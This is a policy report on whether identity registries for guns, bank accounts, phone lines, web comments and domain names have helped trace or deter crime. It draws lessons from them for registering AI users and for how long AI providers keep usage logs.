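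Blais, Gagne and Linteau (2011), in *L'effet des lois en matiere de controle des armes a feu*, studied three Canadian gun laws using homicides from 1974 to 2004. Étienne Blais has defended the laws' effects on homicide, but Mauser told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that one of Blais's articles left out trend lines and used badly chosen variables. Mauser also pointed out that homicide had fallen faster before Bill C-68 took effect than afterwards. This is a fair challenge to crediting the law with the whole decline, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect, since the earlier fall might have slowed anyway.

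Reviewers disagree about what this research shows. A review by Greenberg and colleagues reported that every Canadian study except one found a decrease in homicide. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* (2025) replies that the more rigorous Canadian studies found no benefit, and that the review left out three of them. All three had Mauser or Langmann as an author. The response also reports no measurable effect on homicide in Australia.

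On balance, the evidence makes it unlikely that registries have a large effect on long-gun homicides, but a small effect could easily go undetected. Suppose a country has 100 long-gun homicides a year and a new registry prevents 5% of them. Over ten years, there would be 950 homicides instead of 1,000. If homicides occur independently, the difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of √(1,000 + 950), or about 44, from chance alone. Researchers usually require a difference about twice that size to call it statistically significant, so a simple comparison would show no significant effect even though the registry had saved 50 lives.

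In 2003, the US Task Force on Community Preventive Services, a panel of public-health experts, reviewed research on gun laws, including registration and licensing. It found too little evidence to judge whether the laws worked, and warned readers not to conclude that they didn't. That finding doesn't make the case for a registry either, because a government needs a better reason to spend a billion dollars than the possibility of a benefit too small to measure.

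### Guns from the next state

Homicide rates are an indirect measure of a registry's effect because many other things influence them. Webster, Vernick and Hepburn (2001), in *Relationship Between Licensing, Registration, and Other Gun Sales Laws*, examined a more direct measure, whether guns that police recovered in American cities were first sold by a dealer in the same state. If licensing and registration make it harder for criminals to get guns locally, more of their guns should come from other states.

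Using trace data from 25 cities, Webster and colleagues found that in the five cities whose states had both licensing and registration, an average of 33.7% of crime guns came from in-state dealers. The average was 72.7% in the seven cities with one of the two laws and 84.2% in the 13 cities with neither. Other differences between the cities explained little of the gap between those with both laws and those with neither.

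So the two laws together appear to do far more than either alone. Webster told Time that states got only a marginal benefit from having one of them. That fits the Alberta example, in which the licence determines who may buy the rifle and the register makes the seller accountable for it. However, some of the seven cities in the middle group had registration and others had licensing, so their average doesn't show the effect of registration alone. The study also compared states at one time, instead of following them before and after they changed their laws.

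A lower in-state share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer crime guns. Imagine a city where police recover 100 crime guns a year, 84 of them from in-state dealers. If new laws keep 76 of those 84 from criminals and nothing replaces them, police will recover 24 guns, a third of them from in-state dealers. But if criminals instead replace 50 of the 84 with guns from other states, police will still recover 100 guns, and again about a third will be from in-state dealers.

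Webster thought that the time and expense of finding an interstate trafficker would deter some criminals. That seems likely, but a nearby state with weaker laws reduces both. In the study, cities with more people living nearby in states without licensing or registration got fewer of their crime guns from in-state dealers. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* reports that California had 106 gun laws in 2017, more than any other state, yet 22 states each supplied it with at least 100 crime-related guns that year. California is also the most populous state, so its laws explain only part of this inflow.

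### New Zealand starts again

New Zealand once registered only certain types of gun. In June 2023, it opened a registry for all guns, which it plans to complete by August 2028. Licence holders have to join after certain events, such as buying a gun, renewing a licence or moving house.

Nicole McKee, the associate justice minister, had campaigned to abolish the registry, and in June 2024 she ordered the Ministry of Justice to review it. As Scoop's *Government Commences Firearms Registry Review* reports, she cited concerns that it was not tackling criminals' use of guns, that owners found it demanding, and that their information might not stay private.

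The review, published in May 2025, recommended keeping the registry. According to the Firearms Safety Authority (2025), the regulator that runs the registry, the reviewers found early signs that it contributed to public safety and judged it cost-effective. They also concluded that some licensed owners were passing guns to the black market and that the registry reduced this risk.

McKee rejected the result. She told RNZ (2025) that the review should have established a clear evidence base on safety, costs and the burden on owners, and that it had failed to. Gun Control NZ, a campaign group, called this "sour grapes" because McKee had set the review's terms herself.

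She was right to question the evidence, though her critics also had a point about her motives. When the review came out, only about 36% of New Zealand's active licence holders had registered (81,400 of 229,022), and it was too early to tell whether fewer guns were reaching criminals. The reviewers' conclusion rests more on the sensible idea that owners will be careful with guns registered in their own names than on any measured fall in illegal sales.

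In 2026 the regulator, the Firearms Safety Authority, said in reply to an information request that it had not yet evaluated how well the registry achieved its public safety aims, because it was still building the registry and expected a new law to change its own role. Evidence from Australia can't settle the question yet either, because the country's national register isn't due to be finished until 2028. Australia's governments agreed in December 2023 to create it from separate state and territory records.

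Since June 2025, buying ammunition in New Zealand has also triggered the duty to register. McKee had wanted to delay this change until December 2026 so that trust in the registry could improve (Ministry for Regulation, *Regulatory Impact Statement Purchase of ammunition as an activating circumstance*), but the cabinet went ahead.

Gun owners have a particular reason to worry about leaks, since a stolen list could show burglars which houses contain guns. NZ Herald reports earlier breaches of gun owners' data. Scoop's *Firearm Registry Is An "Expensive Illusion" Of Safety*, which sets out objections to the registry, counts 492 privacy breaches by New Zealand's police in the year to July 2024, up from 281 the year before. It attributes many of them to the registry but doesn't give a number, so it is unclear how much of the rise the registry caused. The ministry's review found that the registry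 met government standards for protecting personal information.

One response is to make the regulator more independent of the police. The Ministry of Justice's *Firearms reform* describes a bill, introduced in December 2025, that would create a new regulator with an independent chief executive and separate its information more clearly from police records. This might reassure some owners, but police would presumably still need access to the registry for it to help them.

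### Would a criminal register a gun?

Many gun owners object that criminals don't register their guns. This is plainly right about smuggled guns, which long-gun registration could do little about. The RCMP evaluation reports that the force's tracing unit handled about 3,500 traces a year and found that a high percentage of the guns had been smuggled.

The objection is weaker for guns that start with a licensed owner. When the RCMP checked the ordinary long guns that Canadian police had seized since November 2008, 46.5% were in the register. Police also seize guns from people in a mental health crisis or a domestic dispute, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of criminals had registered their guns. But such people can be dangerous. The man who threatened his co-worker had a licence and nine registered guns.

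Supporters also argue that registration targets people who sell guns to criminals more than the criminals themselves. In New Zealand, according to Gun Control NZ, a surveillance recording caught a man who diverted guns to criminals saying he was "just waiting for the [2023] election bro", in the hope that a new government would scrap the registry. This is a single remark, reported by a group that supports the registry, but the man evidently thought the registry would hurt his business.

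The Canadian registry could also flag suspicious buyers before police recovered any of their guns. The RCMP told Parliament that its software looked for unusual patterns, such as one person acquiring ten or more guns within 30 days (openparliament.ca). An owner who sold one rifle a year would be much harder to spot.

For him, deterrence depends on the chance that someone will ask to see the rifle. Canada did not check reliably. Between July and October 2005, the agency in charge revoked the registration of 2,653 guns because their owners' licences had expired. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the agency didn't know what had happened to 62% of them. An owner who has quietly sold a gun may not worry much about being caught if officials can't locate guns even after ordering their owners to give them up.

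The other common complaint is that the money would do more good elsewhere. New Zealand's registry costs an estimated 8.5 million New Zealand dollars a year to run, or about $37 for each licence holder, according to NZ Herald. That would be good value if the registry prevented even a few killings, but not if it prevented none. Without a measure of the registry's effect, nobody can show that the same money would achieve more in, say, policing or mental health care, but the people who want to spend it on a registry should have to show that it is worth the money.

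### What would carry over to AI?

Canadian police mostly searched their register by name or address, and they might use a register of AI accounts in a similar way. If detectives already suspected someone of planning a poisoning, they could ask providers whether he had an account and, with legal authority, read his usage log. The log might show what he was planning, which a gun register can't. But routine searches would be harder to justify, because a chatbot account in the house doesn't make most police visits more dangerous.

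An AI provider could also enforce its decisions more easily than Canada did. When officials revoked a gun's registration, someone still had to collect the gun. A provider can cancel an access credential immediately, although the user may open another account, and nobody can recall a downloaded model.

The argument about resale also applies to AI. A programmer who has given a provider his real name may hesitate to sell his API key to a stranger, especially if the provider watches for sudden changes in use. But if the stranger commits fraud with the key, the programmer can claim that a thief copied it. That could be harder to disprove than a false report of a stolen rifle, because the programmer would still have his key even if someone had copied it.

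The American results are less encouraging. Webster and colleagues found that states with strict gun laws got more of their crime guns from other states, even though someone had to transport each gun across a border. An AI user can switch to a foreign provider in a few minutes, so registering AI users in one country would probably deter fewer determined criminals than gun registration does, unless foreign providers had similar rules or only companies that kept a register offered the best models.

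Listing AI accounts would also be much cheaper than listing guns, because the accounts already exist as digital records. Canadian officials had to describe and classify about seven million guns, often from forms that the owners had filled in wrongly. Checking who is behind each AI account could still be expensive, however. Canada's experience is also a reason not to demand every detail that an investigator might one day want.

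An AI company could learn more about the effects of registration than Canada did by introducing identity checks gradually. It could require them for a random half of new accounts, keep its other rules the same, and compare how often each group broke those rules. That would separate the effect of registration from the effects of other safeguards. But some people would avoid the checks by signing up again until they got an account without them, and the company would still miss any abuse that moved to a competitor.

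## Have identity checks on bank customers, phone users and website owners made crime traceable?

Identity checks have helped investigators trace financial crime, but nobody has shown that they raise the share of crimes police solve. The largest measured effect comes from Denmark, where suspected scam shops fell from about 3,000 to about 50 after the national website registry began checking its customers' identities. The registry did this mostly by turning fraudsters away and hardly at all by tracing them.

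Bank accounts, phone lines and website names are more like AI accounts than guns are, because each is an ongoing service that a company can withdraw.

### What a bank knows about its customers

The Leeds fraudster needed somewhere to receive the widower's £30,000. Suppose he used an American bank account, since the United States publishes unusually detailed figures on how investigators use bank records.

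When someone opens an account, a US bank must ask for their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and then check these details. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the bank must also send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A suspicious activity report describes a transaction that the bank thinks may involve a crime. A currency transaction report covers anyone who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not the bank suspects anything. Each cash report gives the person's name, address and taxpayer number, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

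Banks must keep the records for five years, as the Cato Institute notes. That is about 60 times as long as OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs by default.

A trace can begin with the money. The widower's bank has a record of the account he paid, so the police can ask the receiving bank who holds it. If the fraudster has already moved the money, that bank's records show where it went next. When investigators act quickly, they can recover some of it. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a programme that asks foreign governments to stop stolen funds. Victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million to it that year. FinCEN's partners froze $182.2 million of this and returned $95.5 million. They can freeze an account without knowing who really controls it, even when the name on the account is false.

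Investigators can also start with a suspect and look for that person's accounts. FinCEN can send a name to nearly 14,000 financial institutions at once and ask whether they have dealt with that person or company. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent 1,065 requests, covering 6,883 people and companies, and received 64,259 positive answers, or about nine for each name. A detective who wanted to know which AI services a suspect used would have to ask each provider separately.

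### Did the reports start the investigation?

American agencies searched the bank reports almost 64 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. As with Canada's gun register, the number of searches is a poor measure of how many cases they helped to solve.

The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, publish better figures. The percentages below come from their *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. The numbers of cases are those percentages multiplied by the 2,792 investigations reported for the same year in their *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

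| Investigations opened in fiscal year 2025 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Main suspect appeared in at least one report | 88.6% | 2,474 |
| Investigation began with a report | 11.7% | 327 |
| – with a suspicious activity report | 10.4% | 292 |
| – with a report of a large cash transaction | 1.1% | 30 |

So for every investigation that began with a report, more than six began with something else but involved a suspect who also had a report on file. The agents may have learned from those reports where the suspect banked or how much cash he handled. They may also have learned nothing of interest, since anyone who runs a busy restaurant will probably appear in a cash report eventually.

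FinCEN's figures for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) are vaguer. It says that in the 2025 fiscal year the FBI arrested 5,957 people who were "tied to" bank reports. It also links reports to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. But it doesn't say how many investigations began with a report. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), by lawyers who follow the subject, complained about the same gap two years earlier. It pointed out that such figures show that a suspect's name was in the reports, but not what part the reports played.

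Investigators value the data. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed staff at six federal agencies and found that more than 72% had used bank reports in their investigations. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* adds that 59% had used them to start or assist new investigations. However, investigators can search this large database for free, so they have little reason to call it useless, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful.

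William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, was delighted to learn that the FBI used his agency's data, and asked what for. The FBI answered that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony (2026) tells this story in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* to show that the system is about as useful as a phone book. But an access register is meant to supply exactly that information. Verified records that criminals can't easily remove themselves from would be quite helpful to the police, although they might not be worth what American banks spend on them.

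### Three numbers that critics quote

Nicholas Anthony, a research fellow at the Cato Institute, has drawn wide attention to that cost. In his testimony to Congress, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Anthony (2026) claimed that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance and file 28.7 million reports, which prompt only 275 investigations by the IRS. His colleagues at Cato have used the same numbers to argue against KYC rules for AI. All three numbers need correcting, though his broader point holds.

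The 275 is an estimate. Anthony didn't have the IRS's total for 2025, so he averaged earlier years and assumed 2,631 investigations. The real total was 2,792, and 11.7% of that is 327. Even 11.7% of his assumed total is 308. His 275 matches the number of cases that would have begun with suspicious activity reports alone. The estimate also covers only the IRS. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) claims that analysis of bank reports "benefited" the vast majority of more than 27,000 new investigations by Homeland Security. That claim is too vague to add to the total, and FinCEN left Homeland Security out of the next edition.

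The correct total for all reports under the Act is 28.7 million, but about 1.8 million of these were declarations of foreign accounts, which account holders, not banks, file. Suspicious activity reports and cash reports came to 26.3 million.

The $59 billion figure is the weakest of the three. It comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), which was paid for by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance services. Forrester surveyed 160 managers, four-fifths of them in the United States and the rest in Canada. It took the average spending reported by the American respondents and multiplied it by the number of US financial institutions. But 62% of all respondents worked for institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, while most American banks are far smaller. Unless Forrester adjusted for size, which its description of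 the method doesn't mention, the total is probably much too high. The total also includes other work, such as checking customers against sanctions lists.

Earlier surveys in the same series put the American cost at $26.4 billion in 2019 and $45.9 billion in 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal (2022). Costs have surely risen, but they are unlikely to have more than doubled in four years.

GAO examined the accounts of 11 banks and estimated that complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost them between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020). Small banks generally paid more in proportion to their size. Checking customers' identities made up 29% of the cost. Eleven banks are too few to yield a national total, but if that share is typical, most of the expense comes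 from monitoring customers and reporting on them after they have opened an account. A register of AI users that recorded only identities would avoid much of that expense.

Anthony is right that the government collects far more reports than it reads. Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. GAO traced part of the problem to the $10,000 reporting threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and has never raised. Had the threshold risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014.

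An unread report may still prove useful, since nobody knows in advance which customers will turn out to be criminals. The stronger objection to cash reports is that a rule that covers everybody is evidently a much worse source of new cases than a bank employee who has noticed something odd. In the 2025 fiscal year, banks filed about 16,000 suspicious activity reports for each IRS investigation that began with one. For cash reports, the ratio was about 700,000 to one.

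Anthony also argues that if the reports mostly help after the police have noticed a crime, the police could get a warrant and ask the bank for its records. This is a strong argument against sending millions of reports to the government, but a much weaker one against registration, because a warrant would be of little use if the bank didn't know who its customer was or had already deleted the records. Applied to AI, the argument would favour leaving the names and usage logs with the providers until a court orders their release.

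### Small deposits and invented customers

Criminals have had half a century to learn how to avoid the cash reports. The simplest way is to split a deposit, paying in $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Congress made this a crime, known as structuring, and banks look out for it. Anthony complains that deposits just under the threshold are among the most common reasons for a suspicious activity report. A fraudster who tries to avoid one report can therefore trigger another. An AI provider could look for similar behaviour, such as a customer splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. This would be harder than adding up deposits, because the provider would have to judge what the questions were for.

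A more ambitious criminal hides behind a shell company, which does no business of its own. The company opens the bank account, so the bank records the company's name. International standards therefore require the firms that set up such companies to identify their customers.

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether firms obey identity-check rules. For the experiment described in *Global Shell Games*, they posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. They used 21 invented identities, as Sharman explained in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some looked harmless, while others had the profile of a corrupt official or somebody who might be financing terrorism. The researchers varied the emails at random to compare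 how firms responded to each version.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document at all. These were only email exchanges, and some of the firms might have asked for a passport before taking any money. Even so, if each reply has a 22% chance of coming from a firm that asks for no document, a criminal who gets five replies has about a 71% chance of finding at least one such firm.

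Firms were no more likely to comply when the email told them about the identity rules, even if it also mentioned penalties. When the customer offered to pay extra for secrecy, far fewer firms demanded certified documents. Firms were less likely to reply to the possible terrorist and less likely to offer him an anonymous company. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms were also less likely to reply to the possible corrupt official, but that they complied less often with the identity rules in his case.

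In a companion experiment with 1,639 firms in 176 countries, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The firms in tax havens were also more responsive to reminders about international law. Tax havens have been under pressure for years to clean up their reputations, which may explain the difference.

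Resellers of AI access resemble the firms in these experiments. Both earn money from customers whom someone else wants them to identify, and both lose the sale if they insist on proof of identity. An AI company that relies on resellers to check identities should test them as the researchers tested these firms, by sending them invented customers.

### Mexico registers its phones

A father in Puebla gets a call from a stranger who falsely claims to have kidnapped his daughter and demands money. Extortion is among Mexico's most common crimes, and according to El Informador's *Registro de celulares* (2026), the great majority of it happens by phone. Most Mexicans use prepaid lines, which for years they could buy without showing identification.

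The government has tried to end this anonymity three times. It began a register of phone users in 2009 and abandoned it about three years later. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators worldwide, says an official assessment found that the register had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The GSMA is not a neutral source, because operators had to carry out the registration. Congress then approved a second register, which would have stored users' biometric data, such as fingerprints, in a central database. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2022 for violating the rights to privacy and data protection.

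The third attempt started in January 2026, under rules described in Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico* (2026). This time the phone companies hold the records. A customer who registers online photographs his identity card and looks into his phone's camera to prove that he is a live person (Vanguardia, *Líneas telefónicas que deberán registrarse a la CURP*, 2026). The telecommunications regulator says the company then deletes the pictures and keeps only his name and national identity number (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered*). If the father in Puebla goes to the police, they can open an investigation and get a court order for the name behind the caller's number, according to an official cited in Pacheco's *Registro de líneas móviles alcanza el 85%* (2026).

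Six days before the original deadline at the end of June, people had registered only 63 million of 144.6 million active lines. El Financiero's *La renuencia al registro de líneas celulares* (2026) attributes their reluctance to distrust of how the companies would handle personal data. The regulator gave owners of prepaid lines up to six more months and staggered the deadlines by the last digit of the phone number.

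It also began suspending unregistered lines on 15 August, starting with numbers ending in 0. Within ten days, the companies had restored more than 3.6 million suspended lines after their owners registered, according to Riviera Maya News' *Mexico Reactivates 3.6 Million Suspended Cellphone Lines*. By mid-November, 104 million lines were registered. Pulso's *CRT registra 104 millones de números celulares en México* (2026) gives this as about 87% of the lines the regulator expects people to register. That excludes another 25 million lines that the regulator assumes are no longer in use. Including them would lower the share to 72%.

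These numbers show that a government can get most people to register their phones if it is willing to disconnect those who don't. They don't show that extortion has fallen or that the police have caught more extortionists, and it is too early to expect that because the last deadline is 31 December. The GSMA, which has reviewed such laws in many countries, has said there is no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. That could mean that the laws don't work, or that governments haven't measured the laws' effects.

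An extortionist can get round the register by paying a poor neighbour to register a line for him, or by using a stolen phone until its owner blocks it. He may not need a Mexican line. According to a headline in Récord's *¿Cuándo suspenderán las líneas celulares sin registrar?* (2026), users are turning to foreign eSIMs, digital SIM cards that a phone can download from a company in another country. Many of those users presumably just dislike the register, but criminals can use foreign eSIMs too.

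Mexico set its phone registration deadlines by the last digit of the number, which has nothing to do with whether the owner is a criminal. Perhaps by accident, this made it possible to study the effects of registration. In October 2026, numbers ending in 0 had already passed their deadline, while numbers ending in 9 had more than two months left. If police recorded the numbers that extortionists called from, researchers could compare the two groups. A lower count for numbers ending in 0 would show that registration had discouraged criminals from using those lines, but not that crime had fallen, since an extortionist could buy a number ending in 9. Researchers could also test tracing directly by checking whether police identified a larger share of callers on registered lines than on unregistered ones.

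### Real names in South Korea

South Korea tried something closer to a register of AI users. From July 2007, its largest websites had to verify the identity of anyone posting a comment. Users entered their name and resident registration number, which the state gives every citizen, and could then write under a nickname. If a user libelled somebody, the police could ask the website who the user was. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

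The law was meant to deter abuse, but the share of comments that were malicious fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the year after it took effect, according to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator. This before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that abuse would otherwise have increased. But if most abusive commenters had behaved that way only because they thought nobody could find them, the fall should have been much larger.

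Koreans could easily avoid identity checks by using foreign websites. In 2009 Google disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube so that it would not have to verify its users. Koreans could still upload and comment by choosing a different country in their settings.

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services, Nate and Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen details included names and resident registration numbers, which websites used to verify people's identities. Such a breach harms the people on the register and also makes the register less reliable, because a thief can then sign up as somebody else. In the trace formula, this lowers the chance that the recorded person did the act. The damage is also hard to repair, because a national identity number is much harder to change than a password.

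The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. The judges saw no sign that it had significantly reduced illegal posts. They also noted that users had moved to foreign sites and concluded that the benefit didn't justify the restriction on free speech.

Korean websites asked for an identity number that many other people and companies already knew. A provider that compares a live selfie with a passport photograph has a better check, but a breach would expose more unless it deletes the pictures, as Mexico's phone companies are supposed to.

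### Did stored records solve more crimes in Germany?

A German data retention law bears more directly on tracing. From 2008, phone companies had to keep six months of records showing who had called whom, and internet providers later had to do the same for the internet addresses they assigned to customers. The Federal Constitutional Court annulled the law in March 2010, so the police lost access to the stored records after about two years.

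The justice ministry asked the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law, in Freiburg, whether this had left a gap. The institute's study, dated July 2011, examined the share of crimes that police solved between 1987 and 2010, including crimes such as online fraud, where these records should matter most. It found no sign that the share had risen because of the law or fallen after the court's decision. Switzerland had required companies to keep similar records for years, but its police did not systematically solve more of these crimes than Germany's did.

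This is some of the best evidence available on whether longer retention periods help, but the law was in force only briefly, and companies often kept some records anyway for billing. National statistics could also miss a small benefit, as they could with Canada's gun registry. If stored records helped police solve 5,000 more cases in a million, the share of crimes solved would rise by only half a percentage point. Police and prosecutors did tell the institute about investigations that had failed for lack of data.

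The study makes it hard to believe that keeping everyone's records transforms police work. The records could still be decisive in a few serious cases, which is what supporters of AI registration mostly hope for. To test that, researchers would need to follow individual investigations and note where each one failed. An AI provider could do this easily by counting how often the police ask for a log it has already deleted.

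### Denmark's disappearing shops

In November 2017, DIFO, the organisation responsible for website names ending in .dk, looked for fraudulent online shops, many of which sold counterfeit goods. DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* (2018) reports that 3,075 active shops, or 6.73% of all shops with a .dk name, were probably scams.

The registry then began checking its customers' identities. Danes prove their identity with a national digital ID, which the registry compares with the official register of people or companies. The registry assesses applicants from abroad for risk and requires documents from those who look risky, according to Punktum dk, as the registry is now called. By the end of March 2018, the number of suspected scam shops had fallen to 475, or 1.03%. After the registry tightened its checks on foreigners again, about 50 remained, according to DIFO's *More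 than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

DIFO was measuring its own success and had no comparison group. But the number of scam shops fell by 85% in about four months, and it is hard to think of another cause that would act so quickly. Honest shops do not seem to have left in large numbers. Both percentages imply a total of about 46,000 shops, so honest ones must have roughly replaced the scams that closed.

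How the shops disappeared matters more here than how many did. JD Supra's *Domain names .dk a safe zone* explains that DIFO removed names whose holders could not or would not identify themselves. Nobody had to report a fraud, and the police didn't have to find anyone. The swindlers presumably remained free, and many may have been abroad. The Verbraucherzentrale, a German consumer organisation, compared six European registration procedures and concluded that Denmark made it hardest to register a name for a fake shop. Germany's registry did not check identities.

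The checks seem to have had a lasting effect. In 2025 the registry suspended 12 of more than 1.3 million domain names, according to Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain*. Abuse usually stopped soon after somebody contacted the website's owner or host.

The registry's figures don show whether Danes lost less money to fake shops, because a fraudster can sell to Danes from a website ending in .com or .shop. Punktum dk's *Rapport om sikkerhed på .dk* notes that only 7 of more than 3,500 website names on the Danish telecom industry's block lists ended in .dk. This confirms that .dk is clean, but it also means that Danish internet users still faced thousands of harmful or illegal websites, almost all of them registered under other endings.

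Fraudsters made this move when China tightened its rules. In December 2009, China's registry began to demand paper documents from anyone who wanted a name ending in .cn, and for a time it accepted only businesses. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues studied websites advertised in spam and found that spammers largely stopped registering new .cn names and soon switched to Russia's .ru. The rules protected the reputation of .cn but did little to reduce spam. The businesses-only rule also excluded private individuals who had done nothing wrong, whereas most Danes could pass their registry's check in a few minutes.

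### Tracing offenders or turning them away?

Bank customer records are the only one of these registers with much evidence that they help trace crime. One reason they help is that victims of financial crime can usually tell the police where to look. Victims of crimes involving phones or websites usually can too, but this isn't true of victims of AI misuse.

| Service | What the victim can give the police | An easy way round the register |
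|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The account he paid | Another person's account or a shell company |
| Phone line | The caller's number | A foreign eSIM |
| Website comments | The comment and the nickname | A foreign website |
| Online shop | The web address | A name with a different ending |
| AI chatbot | A message that a model may have written | Another provider or an open-weight model |

The widower in Leeds has an account number, and perhaps a phone number and a social media profile. None of these leads directly to the fraudster's AI account. In his case, the police would do better to trace the money first and ask AI providers about the suspect once they had a name. The AI register would then add to the evidence against an existing suspect, as in most of the IRS investigations.

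Identity checks can turn offenders away before they commit a crime, which avoids the difficulty of matching a message to an account. Denmark's results on this are encouraging. A fraudster who runs a hundred fake shops or chatbot accounts needs to open new ones easily, and an identity check makes each one harder to open. The check does much less against a person who needs only one account and is willing to use his own name.

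Identity checks also work less well when criminals have good alternatives. A .com address serves a swindler as well as a .dk one, or better, and the Leeds fraudster could likewise use an open-weight model. Identity checks have a better chance of stopping misuse that only the newest hosted models make possible, and then only until a model that anyone can download is able to do the same.

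## What do AI providers record about their users, and what does the law require?

AI companies check the identity of only some users. By default, they usually log what business customers type and keep the logs for 30 to 90 days. Most of this checking and logging is voluntary. China requires AI services to identify their users and to keep logs for at least six months. Neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act imposes a general duty on chatbot companies to identify their users.

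### Five kinds of identity check

By late 2026, providers were using five kinds of check.

| Check | What it shows | Who holds the details | When the provider asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or phone | Somebody can read messages sent there | The provider | At sign-up |
| Payment details | Somebody can pay from this card or account | The payer's bank, and the provider or its payment company | When the user buys a subscription or API credit |
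| Organisation verification (OpenAI) | Somebody showed a government ID on the organisation's behalf | OpenAI or its contractor | When a developer wants certain advanced models |
| Government ID, sometimes with a selfie (Anthropic) | The user has an identity document and, if asked for a selfie, resembles its photograph | Persona, a contractor | In limited cases, such as access to certain features |
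| Vetted access | The AI company has examined the applicant | The AI company | Before it grants access to a restricted model |

A provider learns little from a phone number or a card payment, but the police can use either to find a company that knows more. If the Leeds fraudster gave a phone number, the phone company may have his name. If he paid by card, a bank has probably checked his identity. Heavy users of an API can't easily avoid paying. OpenAI sorts API customers into tiers by how much they have paid, from $5 to $1,000, according to Ansari, and Anthropic raises customers' limits as they buy more credit. But a fraudster who needs only a few hundred love letters can probably write them on a free account.

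OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reports that each government ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so somebody who wanted twenty verified organisations at once would need twenty IDs. This limit makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, much as Denmark's checks did for fake shops. Verification helps less with tracing misuse. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out that OpenAI verifies the organisation and not each user, so only the organisation's own records can show which employee sent a request.

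Anthropic's check provides more information about the individual. The company may require it when users try to use certain features, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. Users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Since July 2026 the company's privacy policy has covered templates of facial geometry, which are measurements that software can use to compare faces, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. If OpenAI asked only for the document, a thief with somebody else's passport would have more trouble passing Anthropic's check than OpenAI's. But a selfie only shows who was in front of the camera at the time of the check, and anyone who later obtains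 the password can use the account.

Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the pictures. Anthropic doesn't store them on its own systems but can view them on Persona's, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and will disclose them in response to valid legal process. In an investigation, Persona would therefore have the passport picture and Anthropic the conversation, and the police would need both to show that a particular message came from a named person's account.

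The strictest checks apply to the models that could do the most damage. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to the public but limits Claude Mythos to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Vetting can reveal what a customer wants the model for, which a passport doesn't show. A request to write malware is more likely to be legitimate if it comes from a firm that tests banks' defences than from a company that does no security work. A restricted model also has fewer users, so an investigator who knew that a crime required that model would have fewer suspects.

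### How long does the log last?

Knowing who its customers are won't help a provider match a suspicious message to one of them once it has deleted the text.

OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. They can contain prompts, answers and the results of software that looks for misuse. The company may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Conversations that a developer stores through one of OpenAI's features remain until the developer deletes them, so they may be kept indefinitely, but a fraudster can delete them the same day. OpenAI keeps no abuse log for audio transcription.

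The main terms for business customers are as follows.

| Service | Who holds the prompts and answers | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI doesn't; the customer may | OpenAI deletes them after processing |
| Google Vertex AI, standard | Google | 90 days |
| Google Vertex AI, designated models | Google | 60 days |
| Anthropic's most capable models, standard | Anthropic | At least 30 days |
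| Anthropic's most capable models, customer-held logs | The customer | 30 days |

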